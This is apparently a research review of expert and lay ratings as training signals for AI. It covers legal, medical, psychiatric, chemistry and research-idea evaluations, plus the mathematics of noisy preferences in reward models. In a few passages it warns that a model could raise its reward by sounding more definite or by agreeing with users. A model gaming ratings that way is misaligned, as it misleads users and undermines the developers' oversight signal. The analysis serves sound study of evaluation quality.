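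In the last experiment, 110 people tried to tell which advice came from a model and did better than chance, so the preference doesn't seem to depend on the two kinds of advice looking alike. Schneiders and colleagues discuss language complexity as a possible explanation.

Willingness to act on advice doesn't measure its legal quality, and the experiments don't show that the model's advice was worse. Clear advice may do more good than precise advice if people are more likely to follow it. But a lay reader of the advice about the digger would have little reason to suspect that section 196 is the wrong section, or that a rule about conservation areas might not apply.

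A reward model trained on lay ratings would learn what makes advice sound usable to the public. This is useful if another signal covers legal correctness. For example, a developer could use lay ratings to choose between answers that a lawyer has already judged correct. If lay ratings were the only signal, a model could improve its score by sounding more definite, which would make users more willing to act on its mistakes.

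### Which lawyer to ask

Checking whether a statute or case exists takes access to the sources and some legal training. Judging the rest of an argument usually takes a lawyer from the right jurisdiction. An English solicitor may not know how Korean law treats a debtor who gives away property, and may not notice that an answer has left out one of the legal conditions. Zheng and colleagues warn that their 14 questions, designed for US law, may not suit countries such as France or China, where codes play a larger part than precedent.

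Practice area also matters. Choi and colleagues gave each marker a single subject, and Lee and colleagues required knowledge of civil and administrative law. A planning lawyer knows which exceptions usually apply to a demolition, but a criminal lawyer in the same town might have to look them up and could miss one.

A rater's seniority probably matters most when rating persuasiveness or disputed cases. Law students can compare an argument with a judgment, as they did for Raina and colleagues, but few have seen a judge lose patience with a weak point. In the Turkish case, the European court accepted that prison staff couldn't reasonably check large numbers of photocopies for hidden messages. Raina and colleagues describe this as tacit knowledge that the model's answer lacked. A rater who has never had to think about how a prison runs might not notice that it was missing.

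Experienced lawyers are expensive. *JudgmentBench* (2026) collected 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 pairwise preferences on 30 legal tasks from 51 lawyers with 3 to 35 years' experience. The lawyers spent about 242 hours, or roughly five minutes per judgement. The researchers valued the time of lawyers at two large US firms at $1,000 an hour and that of the others at $125, for a total of $48,500. On these figures, the large-firm lawyers worked about 9% of the hours and accounted for 43% of the total value. By contrast, Adhikary and colleagues had a budget of 94 rupees, or about a dollar, per case.

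A developer with a limited budget could divide the work as the Indian project did. Junior lawyers would look up the authorities and check each argument against a list of issues, and a senior lawyer would review the arguments they disagreed on. The senior lawyer should also review a random sample of the arguments they agreed on, because two junior lawyers can easily miss the same omission.

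## Do clinicians agree on what a good answer is?

Physicians disagree about chatbot answers fairly often, even when they are only deciding whether an answer meets one written criterion. Most of the evidence on general medicine comes from HealthBench, a set of clinical conversations that OpenAI released in 2025. Psychiatrists who rated answers to people in distress agreed much less, and it isn't clear how much of their disagreement came from professional conviction and how much from the rating scale.

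### How HealthBench scores an answer

OpenAI worked with 262 doctors from 60 countries to produce 5,000 conversations in 26 specialties and about 48,000 grading criteria, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. The criteria cover accuracy, completeness, communication, awareness of context and following instructions. Each conversation has its own rubric, in which each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points. GPT-4.1 is used to check which criteria an answer meets, and the score is the points earned divided by the maximum possible.

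If a man asks about chest pain, the rubric might give 10 points for telling him to call an ambulance, 5 for explaining the warning signs and 5 for plain language. An answer that does everything except mention the ambulance would get 10 out of 20, the same as one that only tells him to call an ambulance. *GAPS* (2025) criticises HealthBench because the physicians set the points without a transparent rationale or a formal link to graded medical evidence. Other benchmarks try to limit such trade-offs. In *WHBench* (2026), a test on women's health, an answer loses 5 points for failing a safety criterion and 1 for failing a formatting criterion.

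Physicians don't score especially well on rubrics that other physicians wrote. On HealthBench, OpenAI's models o3 and GPT-4.1 outscored physicians. The benchmark's successor, HealthBench Professional, covers consultations, documentation and medical research. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports that doctors with unlimited time and web access scored 43.7 on it, compared with 59.0 for GPT-5.4 in OpenAI's product for clinicians. OpenAI built the test, and about a third of its examples come from doctors trying to expose the models' weaknesses.

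Length may explain part of the gap. The specialists who wrote reference answers for *WHBench* used 94 words on average, while models typically used 200 to 500, and a longer answer has more chances to meet a criterion. But a doctor may also leave something out because she thinks the patient doesn't need it. If whoever wrote the rubric thought otherwise, her answer scores lower because of a difference of opinion.

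### How often physicians agreed

To check GPT-4.1's grading, OpenAI also had physicians judge answers against 34 criteria that physicians had already validated. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed the resulting 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians on 29,511 cases, each pairing one answer with one criterion. Nearly all cases had two judges, and the physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases.

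Physicians marked criteria as met 77% of the time, so kappa is about 0.37. The figures also imply that when one physician marked a criterion as not met, a second agreed only about half the time. For a developer training a model to avoid failures, this is more worrying than the overall rate of disagreement.

Differences in physicians' leniency explained only 2.4% of the variation in the judgements, and removing the votes of the seven most unusual physicians barely changed the rate of disagreement. Borgohain and Mariathas also found no reliable difference in disagreement rates between any two specialties.

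Physicians had separately labelled some of the conversations by type of uncertainty. The judges disagreed on 28.0% of cases where the patient had left something out or phrased the question ambiguously, but on only 13.4% where the medical evidence itself was uncertain, almost the same as where there was no uncertainty (13.2%). Perhaps physicians who disagree about a treatment can still agree that an answer should acknowledge the uncertainty. However, the labels explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

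Borgohain and Mariathas attribute 81.8% of the variation in the judgements to noise in particular cases. This is too high, because their model doesn't separate cases on which physicians split from cases on which they agreed that an answer fell short. Judging by the split rate, disagreement about the same case accounts for roughly 60% of the variation. Some of that disagreement may come from individual physicians being inconsistent. No physician judged the same case twice, but in a breast biopsy study that Borgohain and Mariathas cite, pathologists who were shown the same samples of a borderline type a second time repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time.

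### Three psychiatrists and 360 responses

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) studied answers to messages about mental health, where no laboratory test can settle whether an answer is good. They wrote 90 messages from imaginary users about problems ranging from attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) to suicidal thoughts. The messages varied in severity and in how openly the user described the problem. Four language models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet, answered each message.

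Three certified psychiatrists trained in the United States spent 90 minutes together reviewing the scales and discussing practice ratings. Each then independently rated all 360 responses on eight factors, from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), without knowing which model had written them.

| Factor | ICC, one rater | Alpha | Mean, A | Mean, B | Mean, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | −0.203 | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 |
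| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | −0.014 | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | −0.001 | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.067 | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 |
| Empathy and validation | 0.204 | −0.024 | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.062 | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 |
| Actionability and encouragement | 0.274 | 0.131 | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.209 | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 |

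Under a common convention, an intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) below 0.40 indicates poor reliability. Averaging the three psychiatrists' scores raised the ICC to between 0.22 and 0.56, depending on the factor.

A simpler explanation for the alpha of −0.203 is that some psychiatrists gave higher scores than others across the board. Jafari and colleagues instead interpret it as a sign that when one psychiatrist scored a response high, the others scored it low. Suppose one psychiatrist gives every response a 4 and another gives every response a 2. Their scores for the same response always differ, but two scores drawn at random from all their scores differ only about half the time. Their disagreement is then worse than chance, which makes alpha negative, even though they never rank two responses in opposite orders. The real ratings look rather like this. The ICC for the same factor is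 slightly positive, so the psychiatrists had at least a weak tendency to favour the same responses.

Responses about suicide and self-harm were among the most disputed. The psychiatrists' scores differed from their average by 0.60 points for suicidal thoughts, 0.57 for self-harm and 0.46 for ADHD. Jafari and colleagues call suicide and self-harm the area of greatest disagreement, and seven of the ten most disputed responses concern them. But scores for hallucinations varied about as much as those for suicidal thoughts (0.602 and 0.598 points). The range across categories is also fairly narrow, so the topic made less difference than the study's emphasis on suicide suggests.

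### Three clinical outlooks

After the ratings, the researchers interviewed each psychiatrist for 45 to 60 minutes.

Psychiatrist A, who treats children and adolescents, judged responses mainly by whether they could hurt someone, and generally passed those that avoided harm even if they offered little therapeutic help. A gave the highest scores, with an average of 4.19.

Psychiatrist B, who treats adults, cared most about empathy and practical next steps, because a safe but cold answer can make a person close the chat and not try again. B's ratings averaged 3.76.

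Psychiatrist C, who treats both groups, emphasised that a response suited to one cultural community may be wrong for another, and that a chatbot lacks information about how isolated a user is or what help is nearby. C therefore wanted the chatbot to state its limits explicitly, and gave an average rating of 3.64.

The raters' outlooks differed most on boundaries. C gave a high mark only if the chatbot reminded the user that it was an AI and not a professional. Few responses did, and C gave 332 of the 360 a score of 2. A was satisfied if a response suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. With a pass mark of 3, A would have passed almost every response and C would have failed at least 92%.

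### Conviction or error?

Jafari and colleagues conclude that the psychiatrists disagreed on principle and that better measurement would not resolve the disagreement. The consistent gaps between their scores support this. Psychiatrist A gave a higher score than C in 52% of comparisons and a lower one in 15%, a pattern that careless rating would be unlikely to produce. C's rule about disclaimers explains the long run of 2s very well. Because the psychiatrists trained together, they are less likely to have misunderstood the task.

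However, a psychiatrist can be consistently strict without having a different philosophy. Each outlook in the study belongs to only one person, so we can't tell its effect on the scores from that of the person's habits. The interviews took place after the ratings, so the psychiatrists may have come up with reasons for scores they had given on instinct. They also seem to have relied partly on general impressions, since scores for the severity and likelihood of harm were strongly correlated (0.91), as were B's scores for empathy and boundaries (0.90).

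The new rubric may have caused part of the largest gap. Its boundaries scale combines two questions, whether the chatbot states its role and whether it oversteps that role. A 2 means the response has "no disclaimer" and oversteps into diagnosis or treatment, while a 4 means it states the chatbot's role clearly and recommends professional care where needed. Many responses fit neither description because they have no disclaimer but recommend a doctor and don't overstep. C seems to have scored these on the missing disclaimer, and A on the recommendation. If the rubric had asked two yes-or-no questions, C and A might have agreed on both answers and disagreed only about how much a disclaimer matters. That disagreement would still be real, but much smaller than an ICC of 0.087 suggests.

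In the rubric Jafari and colleagues used, a harm score of 5 means no foreseeable harm. C's averages of 4.73 and 4.78 were the highest, so C saw the least potential for harm, but the study reports that C saw the most. If C read the scale backwards, the scores are mistakes and don't reflect C's clinical judgement.

Nobody rated a response twice, so the study can't show how consistent each psychiatrist was. A stronger test would recruit several psychiatrists for each outlook, have them state their outlook beforehand, and ask them to rate some responses twice. If psychiatrists who shared an outlook agreed much more with each other than with the rest, that would be good evidence of principled disagreement. Jafari and colleagues describe their result as an existence proof and say that other panels need to replicate it.

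*VERA-MH Concept Paper* (2025) describes a safety test for chatbots that talk to people at risk of suicide. In its first round, clinicians' ratings matched 48% of the time on how well the chatbot detected risk and 36% of the time on whether it then acted appropriately. Unlike Jafari and colleagues, the researchers attributed the low agreement partly to how little training the clinicians had received in using the rubric. Both explanations could be right, since 90 minutes of training may remove confusion about a scale but not differences in how much risk clinicians will accept.

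How much the gaps matter depends on the training signal. If each psychiatrist chooses between two responses, a rater's overall strictness has no effect, because a strict and a lenient rater can prefer the same one. Strictness would directly affect a safety filter trained on labels of "acceptable" and "unacceptable".

### Which qualities experts agree on

Experts can agree well about supportive conversation when the quality they rate is visible in the wording. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025) had three experts rate 200 written conversations between people, in which one person shared a problem and the other offered support. The experts rated 21 qualities across four questionnaires.

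Weighted kappa between pairs of experts was 0.74 to 0.84 on whether a reply tried to explore the other person's experiences, and 0.69 to 0.81 for practical advice. Agreement was lower for using paraphrase to show understanding (0.37 to 0.47) and on whether a reply communicated an understanding of the person's feelings, where two of the three pairs were below 0.30. Raters can see a question or a piece of advice in the text, but they have to infer understanding. The experts had little or no training on the questionnaires, so practice might have raised the lower figures.

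*What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026) found a similar split when raters judged chatbot answers to Reddit posts. The study measured whether an answer soothes, reframes or endorses. Suppose someone writes that her sister forgot her birthday and has never cared about her. "That must have hurt" soothes her, "Could she have been overwhelmed?" reframes the event, and "She clearly doesn't care about you" endorses her interpretation. Two raters from a university counselling programme coded 60 answers. Their agreement, measured by weighted kappa, was 0.80 for soothing, 0.69 for reframing and 0.40 for endorsing, although the last figure is very uncertain (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.64).

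Endorsement is probably harder to judge because it often comes in the same sentence as comfort. It can also be right, since the sister may really not care, and the rater has only one side of the story.

These kappas can reasonably be compared with the psychiatrists' ICCs because the two statistics behave much like each other. The psychiatrists' ICC for empathy was only 0.20. Their scale combined warmth, validation and freedom from stigma in a single score, while Chi and colleagues asked about each behaviour separately, first whether it was present and then how strong it was.

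### What users prefer

Chi and colleagues also asked 94 American adults to rate 90 of the answers. The chatbot had written some as a friend, some as a therapist and some without a role. In a larger set of about 9,000 answers, it endorsed more and reframed less as a friend than as a therapist. The lay raters still rated the two roles about equally helpful (2.87 for the friend and 2.78 for the therapist, on a scale from 0 to 4). Even when asked to look for endorsement, a majority noticed only 18 of the 30 instances that both trained raters had marked.

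The finding is limited because these people were reading about someone else's troubles and the average difference in endorsement between friend and therapist was modest. Chi and colleagues also didn't measure whether endorsement harmed anyone. Still, training a reward model on such helpfulness ratings would do little to make it rate the therapist's answers higher, and it could learn to agree with users without lowering its score.

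Experts aren't always the better judges, however. One of Kumar and colleagues' questionnaires asked how much a reply would make its recipient feel understood, accepted or cared for. Experts' kappas with each other on this questionnaire ranged from 0.39 to 0.81. But for replies that the recipients had also rated, the median kappa between experts and recipients was 0.11, compared with 0.33 between crowd workers and recipients. The experts agreed fairly well with each other, but their ratings were a poor measure of how recipients said they felt.

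Kumar and colleagues suggest that recipients and crowd workers may both have given generous scores out of politeness, which would make the two groups look more alike than they are. That may well be true, but the recipient is still the main authority on whether she felt understood. A clinician may be better placed to judge whether the reply was good for her.

### What a text leaves out

A rater has only the message and the answer, whereas a clinician who meets a patient can also see posture and expression, look up the history and ask questions. In one of Jafari and colleagues' messages, a man writes that his after-work routine has become more "elaborate", that mornings are hard and that his wife has been giving him looks, but he never mentions alcohol. In person, a psychiatrist would ask how much he drinks and might notice his hands shaking.

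Suppose a chatbot tells a user to stop drinking tonight. A rater who imagines two beers an evening will find this sensible. One who imagines a bottle of spirits a day will find it dangerous, because sudden withdrawal from heavy drinking can cause seizures. Both raters may know the same medicine and apply the same standard. Psychiatrist B said that two raters may imagine different people behind a message. This is consistent with HealthBench, where disagreement was more common when information was missing.

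A clinician rating a single exchange also can't see what happens next. Psychiatrist A gave the example of a response that reassures someone who needs treatment. The response may feel supportive at the time but delay care for years.

### Why patient outcomes rarely settle it

Like the cardiologists' invented patients, the imaginary users in the psychiatry study have no outcomes. To learn the outcomes of real users, a developer would have to follow them for months, with their consent. It would also be unethical to give suicidal people an answer that clinicians think is dangerous in order to find out whether the clinicians are right.

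The worst outcomes are also rare. If 1% of users harmed themselves after one kind of answer and 0.8% after another, a study would need about 35,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Jafari and colleagues cite a review in which clinical judgement predicted suicide only marginally better than chance, so clinicians' forecasts are a poor substitute for measuring outcomes.

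A whole system's effect on milder outcomes is easier to measure. Chi and colleagues mention a two-week randomised trial in which users of Woebot, a chatbot that delivers cognitive behavioural therapy, reported fewer symptoms of depression. Such a trial can show that a chatbot helps on average, but it doesn't show which of the chatbot's thousands of sentences should be rewarded.

### Which clinician to ask

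A pharmacist with a reference book can check a dose or a drug interaction. Judging whether an answer includes the right questions, or should have told the patient to go to hospital, takes someone who regularly assesses new patients, such as a family or emergency physician. HealthBench's physicians disagreed most on these topics, at rates of 30.0% for seeking context and 25.8% for emergency referrals, so relying on one physician's opinion is risky.

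Specialist questions need specialists, and *WHBench* drew on gynaecologists, cancer surgeons and fertility nurses, most with at least ten years' experience. Borgohain and Mariathas found no sign that HealthBench's physicians agreed more within their own specialty, but they had to guess each physician's specialty from the cases that physician had judged, so they could easily have missed a real effect.

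Raters of answers about suicide and self-harm need experience of assessing risk in person. A developer needs several of these raters, with different approaches, because one psychiatrist's standard could otherwise decide almost every label. Raters should also know what services are available where the user lives, since advice to see a psychiatrist this week is useless where the waiting list is six months. People who have sought help for suicidal thoughts or self-harm can judge whether an answer would have kept them talking, which a clinician can only estimate.

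## Can experts rate ideas and molecules before anyone has tested them?

A rating of an untested molecule or research idea is a forecast, and an expert who understands all the available information can still be wrong. The only way to check the forecast is to make the molecule or do the research. This takes months and is expensive, so developers have an incentive to train on forecasts rather than results.

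### Five thousand choices between molecules

Medicinal chemists design molecules that might become drugs, and they regularly choose which ones to make or test next. In *Extracting medicinal chemistry intuition via preference machine learning*, Choung, Vianello and colleagues (2023) trained a model on such choices by 35 chemists at the drug company Novartis. This is a rare case of training directly on expert preferences in a natural science.

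The chemists saw two molecules at a time and picked the one they would follow up in an early search for a drug. The researchers kept the question vague so that the chemists would answer quickly from gut feeling. In a real project, chemists would usually also have data on how active a molecule is and how the body handles it.

Two trial rounds, with 9 and 14 chemists, measured agreement. In each round, every chemist judged the same 200 pairs and then 20 of them again. Fleiss' kappa between chemists was 0.40 in the first round and 0.32 in the second. Chemists agreed more with their own earlier choices, with an average kappa of about 0.60 in both rounds. Individual values ranged from 0.16 to 1.00, but 20 pairs are too few to measure one person's consistency well.

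The chemists agreed with each other less often than they agreed with their own earlier choices, so their tastes must differ. But on these figures, inconsistency alone would produce about 60% to 67% of the disagreement between them. The true share may be higher, because the repeats came in the same round and some chemists may have remembered their first choice.

In an earlier Novartis study, *Inside the Mind of a Medicinal Chemist*, Kutchukian, Vasilyeva and colleagues (2012) found very little consensus when chemists judged molecules one by one. They asked 19 chemists to go through about 4,000 fragments, small molecules that chemists build up into drugs, and select those they would be willing to develop. One chemist accepted 7% and another accepted 97%. At least three-quarters of the chemists agreed on only 8% of the fragments, and they mostly agreed to reject them. If each chemist had accepted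 fragments at random at the average rate of 45%, they would have reached that level of agreement on about 3%. Choung and colleagues probably found more agreement partly because their chemists chose between two molecules, which removes differences in strictness.

Low consensus doesn't necessarily mean the chemists lack skill. Kutchukian and colleagues point out that several drugs often work on the same target, so two chemists can choose different starting points and both succeed.

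In the main phase, Choung and colleagues collected over 5,000 choices between pairs of molecules. Only one chemist judged each pair, and the researchers treated all 35 chemists as a single rater. They used the Bradley–Terry formula to train their model, MolSkill, to score molecules from these choices. After every 1,000 choices, they picked new pairs for which the model's predictions were most uncertain.

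AUROC measures MolSkill's accuracy. It is the chance that MolSkill gives the first molecule better odds in a pair where the chemist chose the first than in a pair where the chemist chose the second. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC rose from about 0.60 with 1,000 choices to just over 0.74 with 5,000, and was still rising when the data ran out.

### What the chemists' score measures

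MolSkill seems to have learned preferences that chemists would recognise. It gave poor scores to long carbon chains and sugar-like structures, and good scores to ring systems common in drugs, such as pyrimidines and imidazoles. Its scores correlated only weakly (at most about 0.4) with standard computed properties. The strongest correlation was with QED, a widely used formula for how much a molecule resembles known drugs.

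Nobody made or tested the preferred molecules for the study, so the results don't show that they would work better. Choung and colleagues instead checked whether MolSkill could tell approved drugs from molecules enumerated by a program. MolSkill did this much better than QED, but the drugs were also larger, which may explain part of the difference.

An independent test was less favourable to MolSkill. Practical Cheminformatics' *Getting Inside the Mind of the Medicinal Chemist with Machine Learning* (2023) compared scores for marketed drugs, ordinary molecules from the research literature, molecules with troublesome chemical groups, and odd molecules that would mostly be unstable. MolSkill and QED both gave better scores to the first two sets than to the last two. But MolSkill's median score was better for the ordinary research molecules than for the marketed drugs, whereas a score that predicted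 success should have put the drugs first. The tester suggested that MolSkill scored the research molecules better because it had been trained on molecules from the same database. He said he would probably keep using QED, which he understood better.

MolSkill's developers replied that the drug set contained steroids, sugars and other types of molecule that are unusual in such projects. They also said users should first filter out molecules with known problems, because the model had not been trained on any. After this filtering, MolSkill could still separate the odd molecules from the ordinary ones, but QED could not. This supports using MolSkill to filter out strange molecules, which is a more modest use than predicting which of two reasonable candidates will succeed.

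Choung and colleagues also used the score to steer a program that generates molecules. The molecules looked sensible at first, but when the program pushed the score to the edge of the range seen in training, it produced strange and even invalid ones.

MolSkill has since replaced chemists in other work. *E-GuARD*, a project to detect compounds that interfere with laboratory tests, used it to choose which generated molecules to add to its training data. Any mistaken preference the Novartis chemists shared could therefore influence E-GuARD's model, even though its developers never consulted them.

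Another experiment suggests that the value of chemists' feedback depends heavily on the chemist. In *Human-in-the-loop active learning for goal-oriented molecule generation*, a program designed molecules to act on a dopamine receptor. Its own model predicted an average activity of 0.93, but a separate simulated test gave 0.50. Three chemists then gave feedback in separate runs, and the simulated test gave 0.55 with the first chemist, 0.49 with the second and 0.74 with the third. All three made the program's predictions more realistic, but only the third clearly improved the molecules.

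A drug company could test its chemists' forecasts against laboratory results it already has, which would be cheaper than running new experiments, as protein design contests do. It could show the chemists pairs of molecules from old projects they hadn't worked on, ask which they expect to do better, and compare their choices with the results in its archive.

### Forty-three research ideas, before and after

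The best evidence on forecasts about research ideas comes from two linked studies in natural language processing (NLP), the field that works on language models. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), more than 100 NLP researchers wrote ideas, and rated ideas without knowing whether a person or a language model had produced them. The raters judged the AI's ideas more novel than the human ones but slightly less feasible.

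Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, then had 43 researchers carry out 19 of the human ideas and 24 of the AI ideas. The AI ideas came from a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, now an old model. Each researcher chose topics and received a random idea from one of them. They could change details of the experiments but not the core method, and they spent 103 hours on average before writing a short paper. Another 58 experts rated the papers, with four or five raters per paper, again without knowing where the ideas came from.

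| Average score (1 to 10) | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on all four measures. The AI ideas ended up scoring slightly lower, but with only 43 projects that difference could be due to chance. Si and colleagues found significant differences on most measures when they counted all 181 reviews separately. However, several reviews of the same paper aren't independent evidence about whether AI or people produce better ideas.

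Within each group, the first ratings also barely predicted which ideas would do well. The correlation between the first and second overall scores was −0.09 for the AI ideas and 0.16 for the human ones. These estimates are very imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the AI ideas runs from about −0.48 to 0.32, so the raters may have had some foresight that the study couldn't detect. Noise in both sets of ratings would also weaken the correlation. But random noise would mostly average out over a whole group, so it is a poor explanation for why the scores of the AI ideas fell so much further than those of the human ideas.

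The raters' comments suggest a better explanation. Before the experiments, many raters scored an idea on the assumption that it would work. One wrote that the result was "pretty hard to predict" and that the paper would be solid if the experiments succeeded. Afterwards, raters could see that a method barely improved on a simple alternative, cost too much to run or lacked a comparison with earlier work. Some AI ideas were also too ambitious for a small project. One idea earned high marks for excitement partly because native speakers of several languages would judge the results, but the researcher who carried it out used an LLM judge instead to save time and money. Human evaluations were dropped in this way for six AI ideas, although leaving those six out didn't change the main result.

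The final scores are also opinions, so they are an imperfect measure of an idea's worth. The AI ideas lost about a point for novelty after being carried out, even though carrying out an idea doesn't change whether anyone has had it before. The second group of raters may have recognised similarities to earlier work that the first group missed, or disappointing results may have lowered their opinion of everything else. A good idea could also fail because the person carrying it out made poor choices, but raters gave both groups of papers similar marks for code quality and faithfulness to the original idea, so this is less likely to explain the difference between them.

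All the ideas concerned ways of prompting language models, so forecasts in biology or physics could be better or worse. Training on outcomes would be expensive. At the study's rates, paying researchers to carry out the ideas came to about $114,000, or $2,600 per idea, before computing costs. Si and colleagues suggest training models on past results to predict which ideas will work. Such a model would learn from results rather than expert predictions, though published results probably include too few failures.

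### Nine experts and one small model

A developer can try to copy each expert separately instead of combining many experts into one rater. Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, tried this with nine experts who had scored AI-written, patent-based business proposals on criteria such as technical validity, innovativeness and market size. The researchers used a few of each expert's scores to adapt Llama 3.1, an open model with 8 billion parameters, then counted how often it exactly matched that expert's scores on other proposals.

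Without adaptation, the model matched one expert 34% of the time and another only 2%. The researchers tried putting scored examples in the prompt, fine-tuning the model, and model editing, which changes selected parameters to insert a specific piece of knowledge. The best method for each expert matched that expert between 23% and 46% of the time, and no method was best for everyone.

Some of this variation may have little to do with expertise. Across experts, the edited model's accuracy on innovativeness was 4%, lower than random guessing would achieve on any ordinary rating scale, so it must have kept giving scores that the experts rarely used. The study doesn't report the accuracy of always giving an expert's most common score, which would have been a useful comparison.

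Lin and colleagues argue that the model was more accurate where the proposal itself contained the evidence, as with technical validity (36%), than where experts needed outside knowledge. But accuracy was nearly as high for market size (34%), which usually takes a lot of outside knowledge to judge.

When the experts rated some proposals again about three months later, they gave the same score only 37.5% of the time, though no score changed by more than one point. Lin and colleagues don't say how many scores this test included, but their percentages would be consistent with as few as eight.

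### Can experts say what they look for?

Each expert in the study had filled in a questionnaire about their background and how they assigned scores. The most surprising result was that when the researchers added an expert's stated criteria to the background information used for editing, accuracy fell for seven experts, stayed the same for one and rose for one. The largest fall was from 31.7% to 18.3%.

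Lin and colleagues suggest that experts rely partly on tacit knowledge, which they can use but can't fully put into words. They also note that the experts described their criteria after scoring the proposals, so the descriptions may be rationalisations. Tacit knowledge can explain why the criteria didn't help, but it is less good at explaining why they did harm, since an incomplete but true description should at worst be useless. A rationalisation could do harm by pointing the model towards the wrong things.

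The result could also be due to the model or the sample. Researchers developed model editing mainly to change facts, such as the capital of a country, and a small model may handle even an accurate long description poorly. The published percentages are consistent with test sets of only 43 to 148 scores per expert. If the test sets were that small, six of the seven falls were only one to three scores each. If rises and falls were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as seven to one, in either direction, would also happen by chance about 7% of the time. The result is therefore weak evidence for either explanation.

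A better experiment would collect the criteria before the scoring, use a stronger model, and give the model another expert's criteria as a control. If an expert's own criteria improved accuracy more than a colleague's did, they would contain information about her judgement. If both lowered accuracy equally, the extra text would be the likely cause.

The older chemistry study provides stronger evidence that experts describe their judgement inaccurately. Kutchukian and colleagues built statistical models of each chemist's selections and found that one or two properties, such as the arrangement of rings, were usually enough to predict them. On average, the chemists said they had used about eight, and the properties they named had no systematic relation to those in the models. One chemist's choices depended mainly on fragment size, which the chemist hadn't listed.

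The statistical models may have missed criteria that rarely mattered. Rejecting every explosive molecule is an important rule, but it won't show up in a chemist's choices if the set has hardly any explosives. However, the researchers tested their method on simulated choices and found it could detect at least four criteria. Rare rules also can't explain why a chemist would leave out the property that mattered most.

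This is a problem for rubrics, because an expert has to know what she values to write one. The chemist who overlooked size would have left it out of a rubric, whereas a model trained on her choices would have learned it. But the model would learn it even if the preference for larger fragments were only a habit. *Towards Interpretable Models of Chemist Preferences for Human-in-the-Loop Assisted Drug Discovery* proposes a way to separate chemists' likes and dislikes into individual preferences that people can inspect. A chemist could then decide which of her preferences to keep.

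### Experience that helps with forecasting

According to *The Chemical Imitation Game*, an experienced medicinal chemist considers not only a molecule's resemblance to known drugs but also whether a laboratory can make it affordably, whether the body will process it safely, whether it could plausibly act on the target and whether the company could patent it. A chemist who has taken molecules through several projects has seen some of these things go wrong. She has probably learned less from the molecules she rejected, because they usually never get made.

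Recent experience running similar experiments helps people rate research ideas. One AI-generated idea in Si and colleagues' study relied on a dataset that didn't exist, which somebody who worked with such data might have noticed before the project began. Raters also need enough practical experience to estimate what a person can finish in three months.

Rating business proposals takes more than one kind of expert. Lin and colleagues' nine raters were three NLP researchers and six people from the IT industry, with an average of 6.4 years' experience. They were probably better qualified to judge whether a product would work than whether anyone would buy it. An experienced salesperson or investor in the product's market might judge demand better, although its success also depends on competitors, timing and luck.

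## What does a model learn from ratings that are wrong?

A rater can click the wrong button, miss a flaw that all her colleagues also miss, or apply a standard that other experts reject. Random mistakes mostly weaken what a model learns. Flaws that all the raters miss are more dangerous, because training favours outputs that contain them. If raters apply conflicting standards, the model can learn to give an answer that none of them would have chosen.

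### Random errors

Suppose raters would choose answer A over answer B with probability P, but a random share e of their choices comes out the wrong way round. The share of recorded choices for A is then

recorded share = (1 − 2e) × P + e

If P is 0.9 and e is 0.2, the recorded share is 0.74. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the gap between the two rewards is ln(P / (1 − P)). Using the recorded share in place of P reduces the fitted gap from 2.20 to 1.05. Answer A still gets the higher reward, as it will whenever e is below one half.

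Random errors shrink large reward gaps more than small ones. With e = 0.2, a gap of 0.41 (P = 0.6) falls to 0.24, and a gap of 4.60 (P = 0.99) falls to 1.35. No fitted gap can exceed 1.39, however bad the worse answer is. An answer that recommends a fatal dose, which raters would almost always reject, therefore loses only slightly more reward than an unclear answer that they would reject 90% of the time.

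Training also changes the language model less when the gaps are smaller. Under RLHF, the best possible model's probabilities scale with exp(r/β). If β is 0.5, a gap of 2.20 multiplies the odds of A over B by 81, and a gap of 1.05 multiplies them by 8. A developer can lower β to compensate, but this also strengthens the effect of every other mistake in the reward model.

More data repairs part of the damage, because the errors for and against each answer even out over many choices and the reward model puts more pairs in the right order. For close pairs, a developer needs about 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many choices as with raters who make no random errors, which is 2.8 times as many if e is 0.2 and 25 times as many if e is 0.4. At $30 per judgement, if e is 0.2, the cost of a data set that would otherwise need 10,000 physicians' choices would rise from $300,000 to about $830,000.

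*How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (Im and Li, 2025) proves that the error rate DPO and similar methods can tolerate approaches 50% as the number of comparisons grows, provided good and bad answers are easy to tell apart. The model needs far more data when they are hard to tell apart, which is more likely with expert ratings because experts often compare answers of similar quality.

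Extra data doesn't restore the size of the gap, because even a million choices would still split 74 to 26. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, reverse the shrinkage with a formula:

true gap = ln[(exp(fitted gap) − a) / (1 − a × exp(fitted gap))], where a = e / (1 − e)

In the example, a is 0.25 and the gap returns to 2.20. Wang and colleagues built this correction into the penalty that training minimises, and report better results than existing methods on general datasets.

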